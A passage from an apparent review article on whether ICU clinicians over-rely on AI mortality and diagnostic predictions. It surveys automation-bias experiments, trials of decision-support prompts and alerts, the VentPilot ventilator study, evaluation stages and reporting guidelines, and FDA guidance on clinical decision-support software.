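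A secondary outcome, whether each clinician would recommend a change to comfort-focused care, is more useful for studying reliance because it adds a decision to the estimate. If clinicians who see the score recommend that change more often for similar patients than those who don't, the score has influenced decisions, though not necessarily for the worse. The researchers could also calculate ProVent 14 for patients in both groups and check how much more closely estimates follow it when clinicians have seen it. That would measure the score's average influence, but not its influence on any one clinician, because the registration does not mention asking clinicians for an estimate before they see the score.

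*Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* began in June 2024 and was still recruiting in May 2026, and the researchers have published no results. If they also asked clinicians in the ProVent group for an estimate before showing them the score, they could calculate each clinician's weight of advice and check whether those who changed their estimates most did so for patients whose score was right.

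## Do clinicians over-rely on predictions?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice about a diagnosis. No experiment appears to have tested whether they follow wrong predictions of 90-day mortality or prolonged ventilation. In the closest studies, cancer doctors who saw accurate survival predictions changed many of their estimates but almost none of their decisions. Intensive care doctors refused most of the dangerous drug doses that a simulated AI system recommended. Neither result shows how a doctor would respond to a plausible but wrong prediction of an 80% risk of death.

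### Cancer doctors and survival predictions

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning, which covers the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then reread the case with one added sentence from an invented algorithm and answered the same questions.

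The researchers randomised whether that sentence gave a range in months (such as 18 to 24), compared the patient with the doctor's other patients (such as "a poor prognosis"), or did both. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark, which they took from a published index and adjusted with advice from lung cancer specialists.

| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates |
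|---|---|
| The case alone | 54.9% |
| The case and a comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
| The case and a range in months | 82.3% |
| The case, a range and a comparison | 88.2% |

Estimates hardly improved with the comparison alone, so the chance to answer twice cannot explain the gains with a range. With a benchmark of 21 months, any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist could be accurate just by picking a number from the range on the screen. Even so, 12 to 18% of the estimates made with a range were inaccurate, so some oncologists gave a good prediction too little weight.

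The clinicians' decisions barely changed after they saw a prediction. Beforehand, they recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed 1.3% and 0.7% of these recommendations. But they had little reason to change them, because guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, however long they are likely to live. A decision about life support depends much more on prognosis, so a mortality score could have a greater effect on it.

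The experiment could not detect over-reliance because every prediction was accurate by design, so an oncologist who copied the algorithm without thinking would have had a perfect score.

### Doctors who write down their own prognosis

A prediction can influence a doctor by adding information or simply by drawing attention to the prognosis. Alison Turnbull and colleagues studied the effect of attention in two randomised trials, in which intensive care specialists recorded their own expectations without any AI.

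The first was *A scenario-based, randomized trial of patient values and functional prognosis* (2014), in which 630 American intensivists read ten scenarios about a "Mrs. X", whose risk of dying in hospital varied between scenarios. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, she had been on a ventilator for 48 hours in all of them. After each scenario, the intensivists rated how likely they were to bring up withdrawing life support with her family.

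The control group read that Mrs. X did not want life support without a reasonable chance of living independently. A second group read that she wanted life support whatever her future abilities. A third group read the control version but first had to record how well she would probably function in three months. Intensivists in this third group were 49% more likely than the control group to say they would discuss withdrawing life support (95% confidence interval 20 to 85%), although recording a prognosis gave them no new information.

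GeriPal links this to the focusing effect, in which people give more weight to something they have just been asked to consider. The difference was not significant in the two scenarios with the lowest risk of death or the two with the highest. The prompt therefore seems to matter most when the outcome is uncertain, which is also when doctors are most likely to want a model's prediction.

Mrs. X's wishes made no detectable difference to whether intensivists would discuss withdrawing life support. In the two groups without the prompt, the share who would probably or definitely do so rose from about 4% at the lowest risk of death to 70–75% at the highest. If severity already influences this decision so strongly, a prominent mortality score could strengthen its influence. However, the researchers tested the prompt only when Mrs. X would refuse life support without a chance of independence. Discussing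 withdrawal was consistent with those wishes, so the trial cannot show whether the prompt would have the same effect for a patient who wanted to continue life support.

The second trial measured what doctors said rather than what they intended. In *Effect of Documenting Prognosis on the Information Provided to ICU Proxies*, Turnbull, Hayes and colleagues (2019) had 116 intensivists read the record of an invented patient on his third day in intensive care. Half of them, chosen at random, also answered three questions about his prognosis. Each intensivist then met an actor playing the patient's daughter. *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings* adds that the patient was 81, his risk of death was 88% according to a severity model, and the actor played a passive daughter who would accept the doctor's recommendations.

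Of the 63 intensivists who recorded a prognosis, 79% expected the patient to die in hospital. Only 13% offered his daughter the option of comfort care for him, the same share as in the control group. But 68% told her that he was sick enough to die, compared with 43% of the control group. Recording the prognosis seems to have made doctors more candid without changing the options they offered, though the trial was too small to rule out a rise or fall of about 12 percentage points in the share offering comfort care.

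The two trials' results are compatible. Doctors may intend to raise withdrawal but put it off when they meet the family, especially at a first meeting. This patient was also very likely to die, and in the 2014 trial the prompt had no significant effect in the highest-risk scenarios.

These results also affect how researchers should test mortality scores. If doctors who see a score behave differently from doctors who provide usual care, the cause could be the score or the act of thinking about prognosis. The ProVent 14 trial described earlier avoids this problem because clinicians in both groups have to make a prognosis.

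### Intensivists and unsafe drug doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied how 38 intensive care doctors responded to dangerous advice on a simulated ward in London. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for the next hour, then saw the doses an AI system recommended.

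The researchers had made up the system and its advice, but told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records. In two of the six cases the system gave unsafe advice, such as a much higher dose of the blood-pressure drug for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised. The doctors could then change their prescriptions or ask for a senior opinion. They also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically.

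The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The abstract more reassuringly compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the nurse tried to change the doctor's mind and succeeded 5% of the time.

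The weight of advice, which measures how far doctors moved towards the recommended dose, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. This may mean that recommendations influenced doctors' prescriptions even when the doctors would have stopped those recommendations, but it could also mean that doctors gave little weight to either kind of advice. They did not adopt the extreme doses. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the doctors' final dose of the blood-pressure drug was on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from unsafe advice and 0.04 away from safe advice.

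That analysis covers the 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers could record. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations next to it, although 19 doctors were too few to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often either. The doctors seem to have used what they already knew about the patient to notice that a dose was wrong.

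This is good evidence that intensivists can catch gross errors when they have time to think. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have been easier to catch than most real errors. A wrong mortality prediction would rarely stand out as clearly. If a patient has spent two weeks on a ventilator, a predicted 80% risk of death looks believable even if the true risk is 50%.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

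Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants responded to less obvious errors. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

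Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians using a model that mixed the two kinds of prediction would do worse than without it if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the drop in accuracy came mainly from clinicians accepting diagnoses that the patient did not have.

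*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the original suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases, so the loss in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little here that OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-4o with much stronger models.

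*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the largest effects. In the study, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Share of correct answers, or score | With correct or standard advice | With wrong or biased advice | Without AI |
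|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | 75.9% | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| Six written cases with ChatGPT-4o | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half of the cases) | Not measured |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3% | 45.5% | Not measured |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% | Not measured |

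Without a measure of unaided performance, the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without advice, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, rather than the full 60. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients.

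Clinicians can also make omission errors, missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In intensive care, a predicted risk that is too low could delay a conversation the family needs.

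Clinicians don't necessarily trust machines more than people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

### How far this applies to prognosis

Wrong advice may do the most harm when clinicians cannot easily check it. Sánchez suggests this as an untested explanation for why AI has helped more with mammograms and colonoscopies than with open-ended diagnosis. In those two tests, a doctor can look again at the spot the system has marked. A prediction of death is even harder to check than a diagnosis, because the outcome may be months away.

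But intensive care doctors have advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. They have often watched the patient for days, and they can ask nurses and colleagues and wait before deciding. The high error rates in the experiments may also have changed how much participants trusted the advice. We therefore can't use the 11-point loss in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment to estimate the harm from wrong mortality predictions.

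Developers are already building tools for decisions about life support. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes one that shows an intensivist what percentage of colleagues would continue treatment, try it for a limited time or withdraw it, given facts such as the patient's age, frailty and expected impairment. The percentages come from intensivists' choices about fictitious patients, so a high figure for withdrawal is not evidence that a patient would die on continued treatment, though a doctor in a hurry could easily read it that way.

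### What reduces over-reliance?

Developers often propose explaining a model's predictions as a safeguard, on the theory that doctors will notice when the reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them. The difference of 2.3 points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have helped a little or not at all.

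*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which explanations also added little to correct advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. Doctors' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations work. In the sepsis simulation, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much they looked at it.

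A simple score such as ProVent needs no separate explanation because a doctor can see every point that goes into it. That would help a doctor notice a wrong platelet count, but it would not have shown a doctor in Vienna that the published death rates were too high for local patients.

Displaying a prediction's uncertainty is sensible, but very little evidence supports it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output. Sánchez also recommends displaying uncertainty, but neither cites a test of whether this reduces over-reliance. Parikh and colleagues gave survival as a range but did not compare this with giving a single number. A mortality model already gives a probability, so the useful addition would be an estimate of how far that probability could be wrong for similar patients.

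The evidence on training is also weak. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong suggestions still misled them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course could have reduced the harm considerably or had no effect.

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings after wrong suggestions as the least experienced, so clinical experience protected them to some extent. However, Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 140 radiologists in which the effect of AI on performance did not depend on experience.

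The most promising safeguard is to have doctors commit to an estimate before they see the prediction. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with AI. Among lay people, persuasive explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with an explanation.

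Answering before seeing the AI's output does not prevent every error. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently could not tell good influence from bad. Students know less than intensivists, so they may be less able to defend a first answer.

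The oncologists and the intensivists in the sepsis simulation all gave their own answer first, so those experiments may underestimate over-reliance in everyday use. A hospital that asked for a first estimate as a safeguard would need to watch for a possible side effect, since recording a prognosis made doctors in the 2014 trial more inclined to discuss withdrawal.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

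Clinicians also give accurate advice too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

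Other research has also found reluctance to rely on algorithms. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Parikh and colleagues cite work in which some radiologists gave their own intuition more weight than accurate AI. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment, the oncologists named the algorithm as the main influence on their estimate in only 19.6% of cases where they had seen its prediction.

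Clinicians who ignore a good prognostic model can make less accurate predictions. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022), a model predicted three-month mortality better than 74 oncologists did in 2,041 patients with advanced cancer. Those oncologists would probably have predicted more accurately if they had given the model substantial weight. The model's advantage was not significant for lung cancer, the disease in Parikh and colleagues' cases, so doctors would also need to know for which patients a model is better.

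A prediction may have more effect when it comes with a prompt to act. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes an American study of 20,506 people in which a machine-learned model triggered reminders to clinicians. Documented conversations about serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Because the predictions and reminders came together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase.

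## What have trials in working intensive care units shown?

In trials in working intensive care units, decision-support software has often changed what staff do but has seldom improved survival. No completed trial appears to have given doctors a machine-learned prediction of 90-day or one-year mortality and then followed their patients. None appears to have tested a model as a guide to tracheostomy either. The closest trials tested prompts to clinicians. Prompting them to record their own prognosis changed little. Prompting them to offer comfort care sent more patients to hospice, with no detectable change in hospital deaths.

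### Ten trials, two with fewer deaths

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials of software meant to influence decisions as staff make them. Their search, which ran to November 2025, found ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. Eight improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported lower mortality, one with a model that predicts sepsis and one with a machine-learned early-warning system.

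The sepsis trial is probably the one that Shimabukuro and colleagues ran in two units in San Francisco over three months from December 2016. An algorithm monitored patients for severe sepsis and alerted staff to examine them. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* reports that 21.3% of the 75 patients in the control group died in hospital, compared with 8.96% of the 67 patients in the algorithm group, which works out to 16 deaths and 6 deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate, calculated from these counts, is about 1 to 24 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small or very large.

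The early-warning system is probably CONCERN, which Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested in four American hospitals in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024). Nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more notes. CONCERN uses boosted trees to estimate the risk of deterioration within 24 hours from these patterns, and shows it to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon. The researchers randomised 74 units to show the icon or not. Across 60,893 admissions, mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented per 250 patients according to NEJM Journal Watch.

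Most patients in CONCERN were not in intensive care. Only 21 of the 74 units were ICUs, and the death rate, below 1%, was far lower than that of people who have spent a week on a ventilator. If Munoz and colleagues included CONCERN, more than half of their 100,000 "ICU patients" came from it.

Rossetti and colleagues' method of counting deaths also makes the result harder to interpret. Their totals, 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without, include only patients for whom death was the first bad event. A patient who died after an unexpected transfer to intensive care apparently counted as a transfer. Unexpected transfers were about 25% more frequent with the icon, so the count may omit some deaths. But the system could also have saved lives through earlier transfers.

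Both systems warn staff of treatable emergencies. A high mortality score on day 14 of ventilation may instead lead a team to treat less, so a benefit from sepsis alerts is no evidence that such a score would be safe. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who already had comfort-care or do-not-resuscitate orders, and Munoz and colleagues describe no results on treatment limitation or tracheostomy.

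### Prompting clinicians about prognosis and comfort care

The most relevant trial, reported in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025), did not use a predictive model. It covered 3,500 hospital stays in 17 intensive care units at 10 hospitals. The patients were adults with a chronic serious illness who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. The trial tested whether prompts in the electronic record would lead clinicians to consider these patients' prognosis and offer comfort-focused treatment when it was poor, as guidelines already recommend.

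The trial compared usual care with each of two prompts alone and with both together. One prompt asked clinicians to record how they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other asked whether they had offered a comfort-focused alternative and, if not, why not.

It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site begins with usual care and the sites switch to the intervention one after another, in random order. A simple invented version has three hospitals and one intervention:

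| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Usual care | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Hospital B | Usual care | Usual care | Prompt | Prompt |
| Hospital C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Prompt |

Researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not switched yet. The design suits changes to a record system, which are hard to switch on for one patient and off for the next. But the prompt periods come later, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the prompt. This was a serious concern for Courtright and colleagues, whose trial ran from February 2018 to October 2020, which included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers have to adjust for time, and the result depends partly on how well they do it.

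The main outcome was length of stay in hospital, with every death counted as a stay at the 99th percentile, longer than almost any real one. Without such a rule, an intervention that hastened deaths would seem to shorten stays. Suppose that in a group of five patients, the one who would have gone home after 14 days dies on day 5 instead:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 4 (died), 6, 9, 14, 30 | 4 (died), 5 (died), 6, 9, 30 |
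| Median stay, as recorded | 9 | 6 |
| Median stay, each death counted as 60 days | 14 | 30 |

With one more death, the recorded median improves but the adjusted median gets much worse. However, the rule treats every death as the worst possible result, even when the patient preferred comfort care to months on a ventilator. Courtright and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once counting deaths as very short stays, at the fifth percentile, and once without ranking deaths. The results were similar.

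Clinicians completed the forms for 75% of patients. Neither prompt changed length of stay or hospital mortality, alone or in combination. Overall, 35.7% of patients died in hospital. The prompt about comfort care did have an effect on what happened to some of them:

| | Usual care | Comfort-care prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged to hospice | 7.3% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Difference from usual care, after adjustment (95% confidence interval) | – | 6 points (1 to 10) | 6 points (0 to 12) |

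With the comfort-care prompt alone, clinicians also wrote comfort-care orders sooner, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. The other 20 secondary outcomes did not change. About one of the 22 outcomes would be expected to differ by chance, so these two findings need some caution. However, they are consistent with each other and with the effect a prompt to offer comfort care would be expected to have.

Hospital mortality is a weak measure of harm here because patients discharged to hospice leave hospital alive but usually die soon afterwards. A rise in hospice discharges could therefore hide a rise in early deaths. It could equally mean that people who were about to die did so where they preferred. The trial cannot show which patients would have lived longer with more treatment.

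In Courtright and colleagues' trial, the prompt to record a prognosis had no detectable effect by itself. A similar question in Turnbull's scenario experiment had made intensivists much more willing to say they would discuss withdrawing life support. Doctors in the trial may have spoken more frankly to families, as those in her simulation did, without changing any of the outcomes the trial measured.

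This trial used clinicians' own prognoses, so it tested what clinicians do once they have a prediction. It does not show whether a more accurate prediction would have changed more. Writing down what they expected did not change how clinicians acted unless a prompt also raised the alternative, which suggests that lack of a forecast was not the main obstacle.

### When doctors receive a prognosis

SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatment), an older and larger project, did give doctors computed prognoses. It published its trial in 1995. *Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral* reports that the study as a whole covered 9,105 hospital patients. To enter, a patient had to have one of nine serious illnesses, survive more than 48 hours and still be in hospital after 72 hours.

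SUPPORT's model estimated a patient's chance of surviving 180 days. According to *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, it used the patient's diagnosis, age, neurological state, time in hospital before the study, and 11 physiological measurements from day 3. Doctors received the prognostic information, and nurses helped plan future care.

SUPPORT did not improve the quality of end-of-life care. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, a protocol for a later project, mentions one suggested reason, that SUPPORT did too little to change how doctors and hospitals worked. It adds that doctors and families often remain unsure what to do even when they know the prognosis, and that most units then continue aggressive treatment by default. A predicted probability of death does not change that default unless somebody arranges a meeting to reconsider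 treatment.

SUPPORT tested the predictions together with the nurses' work, so its failure does not show what effect the predictions had on their own. Doctors might have ignored the predictions or already expected the same outcomes. Intensive care has also changed a great deal in thirty years. SUPPORT is still a strong reason not to assume that better information will improve decisions.

A recent Australian trial outside intensive care also had a disappointing result. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* reports that 14 clinical teams in three hospitals received warnings about older patients who might be near the end of life. *Process evaluation of a tailored nudge intervention to promote appropriate care* explains that staff used two checklists to screen patients aged 75 and over twice a week. The doctors then got an alert and an email. Among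 4,268 flagged patients, with a median age of 84, the share admitted to intensive care did not fall significantly, with an estimated difference of one percentage point.

Cancer clinics have had more success with machine-triggered reminders like those described earlier. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, probably part of the same project, describes a stepped-wedge trial in which 78 clinicians received mortality estimates along with the reminders. *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* gives the result, a fourfold rise in the rate of advance care planning among 14,607 patients.

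In this trial, the reminder specified an action, and the researchers counted how often clinicians took it. Courtright and colleagues' comfort-care prompt also changed the behaviour it targeted. The Australian warnings were meant to achieve a less direct outcome, avoiding ICU admission, which depends on the family, the ward and what happens overnight. A trial of a mortality score should therefore specify what clinicians are supposed to do with the score, and measure both whether they do it and what happens to the patient.

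### From old records to a randomised trial

Researchers usually evaluate a clinical model in stages, each of which lets them answer a question they could not answer in the one before. Each stage has its own reporting guidelines.

| Stage | What researchers do | What they can learn | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Run the finished model on old records | Discrimination and calibration in past patients | TRIPOD+AI |
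| Silent running | Make live predictions and hide them from clinicians | Whether accuracy holds with current patients and incomplete live data | TRIPOD+AI |
| Early live use | Show predictions to a limited group of clinicians | How people use the model, and where it causes errors | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients, clinicians or units to have the predictions or not | Effects on decisions and patients | CONSORT-AI |

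Zachariah and colleagues used silent running for the cancer model described earlier, hiding its predictions from oncologists for 20 months. Silent running is especially useful for predictions of death, because doctors who can't see a prediction can't act on it in ways that make it come true. Doctors' own pessimism can still be self-fulfilling, so silent running removes only the model's contribution to the problem.

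In *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, Sjövall and Persson (2022) report a randomised trial of 305 patients in Malmö, Sweden. Their algorithm made predictions for every patient but issued alerts in only one group. In the other, silent group, the researchers could check the algorithm's accuracy without alerts affecting the outcome.

The same design would suit a mortality model. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of around 80%, and doctors see the prediction for half of them. If doctors withdraw life support from 45 patients whose scores are visible and 30 whose scores are hidden, showing the prediction has probably led to about 15 extra withdrawals. Researchers could then compare survival in the two groups. They would need the hidden scores to identify the 100 comparison patients.

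The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline recommends that developers state the intended users and the expertise they need. DECIDE-AI goes further, recommending that researchers report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations and, where relevant, whether they changed their minds because of it. CONSORT-AI recommends that trial reports give the version of the algorithm, the expertise of its users, and how its output contributed to decisions.

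A study could follow all three guidelines and still not measure over-reliance, because none of them requires researchers to collect clinicians' first estimates or calculate how often clinicians followed bad predictions. They are reporting guidelines, so following them can reveal a flaw in a study's design but can't correct it.

Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports frequently gave incomplete details of where the data came from, which version of the algorithm was used, and how people interacted with it. The CONCERN team shows that fuller reporting is practical. The supplement to its final paper, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, contains a checklist that covers both AI interventions and randomisation by unit.

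These omissions are most damaging when a trial finds no benefit. If a mortality score made no difference because doctors never opened it, a hospital might try displaying it better. If doctors read and believed the score but didn't change their care, a better display would be a waste of money. If the score helped some patients but led doctors to give up on others too early, the average effect could also be zero, and the hospital should stop using it.

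### A few more days off the ventilator

Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system for adjusting ventilators, on 1 October 2026. Its result came from old records and could easily be mistaken for a benefit. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Azra Bihorac, describes their findings.

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings. It uses offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm analyzes recorded sequences of patients' conditions, doctors' choices and results to learn which choices were followed by the best results. The algorithm never tries a setting on a patient during training. Lee and colleagues also built intensivists' preferences into VentPilot.

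The VentPilot study used records from 4,296 adults, 3,002 of them to develop the system. Among another 283 at Seoul National University Hospital, patients had 5.0 more ventilator-free days if their doctors' choices were closer to what VentPilot would have advised. Researchers usually define these as days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, with zero for a patient who dies. Among the other 1,011, at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, the difference was 3.1 days.

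Doctors chose these patients' settings for their own reasons, without following VentPilot, and some choices happened to be closer than others to what it would have recommended. In the invented example below, the settings have no effect. Half of the patients have lungs that are easy to ventilate, and doctors can keep most of them on the recommended settings. The other half have stiff, damaged lungs, and doctors more often have to depart from those settings.

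| | Care resembled the recommendation | Care differed | Ventilator-free days, whatever the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to ventilate | 40 patients | 10 patients | 20 |
| Hard to ventilate | 20 patients | 30 patients | 8 |
| Average ventilator-free days | 16 | 11 | |

The patients whose care matched the recommendation have five more days off the ventilator, even though following it would have gained them nothing. Lee and colleagues weighted their comparison to make the groups more alike, but as with the tracheostomy records, weighting corrects only for recorded differences.

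They also estimated how well VentPilot's choices would have performed, with a method called fitted Q-evaluation. In its standard form, it assigns a value Q to each choice by working backwards through the records:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s is the patient's condition, a is the setting the doctor chose, r is the immediate reward for how the patient did, and s′ is the patient's next condition. The system would then choose the setting π(s′), and γ, a number up to 1, can give later rewards less weight. The algorithm repeats the calculation, averaging over similar patients, until the values settle.

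VentPilot did better than the clinicians on this measure too, but the measure is in units of reward, not days. It is also calculated from records of past care, so it can be distorted as well when the records omit a doctor's reason for a choice. Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, considers VentPilot promising enough to test further, and Lee and colleagues call for studies of its safety, usability and clinical impact. Researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to VentPilot-guided care to find out whether it gives them more days off the ventilator.

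### American and European rules

Developers do not always need a trial, or even a regulator's permission, before a hospital uses their software. Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the law on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is excluded if it meets all four criteria:

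1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA names automation bias under the guidance's fourth criterion and defines it to include errors of both commission and omission. It reasons that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not meet the criterion.

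Two of the FDA's examples are software that predicts death. The first estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant, to help with planning and shared decision-making before the operation, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. The second uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care, and the agency still regulates it as a device.

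A ProVent 14 score that a doctor calculates before a family meeting looks more like the transplant example. APPROVE looks more like the other example because it recalculated its warnings every four hours. A hospital could probably adopt a long-term mortality score such as ProVent without FDA review, although the guidance is not binding and the FDA has not ruled on ProVent. The exclusion does not cover software that makes recommendations directly to patients or caregivers, so an app that advised a surrogate on whether to continue life support would be a device.

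The urgency of a decision is a poor guide to how much harm over-reliance on a prediction can do. A family may have a week to consider withdrawing the ventilator, but they cannot reverse the decision afterwards. Extra time also helps little if nothing at the bedside would show that the prediction is wrong.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, criticises the FDA's concern about automation bias in urgent decisions. It argues that doctors make such decisions all the time, and that the agency cites only a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That article is weak support, but the experiments by Jabbour, Dratsch and their colleagues provide the clinical evidence that it lacks.

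Cooley also explains that the new guidance is looser than the 2022 version. Software can now qualify for lighter treatment even if it offers only one recommendation, and the FDA no longer automatically disqualifies software that produces a risk score.

The guidance's advice on labelling may be its most useful part for a mortality model. The FDA recommends describing in plain language the data behind the software and its test results, including groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends showing any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Such a label could have shown a doctor in Vienna that ProVent's highest death rate came from 14 American patients.

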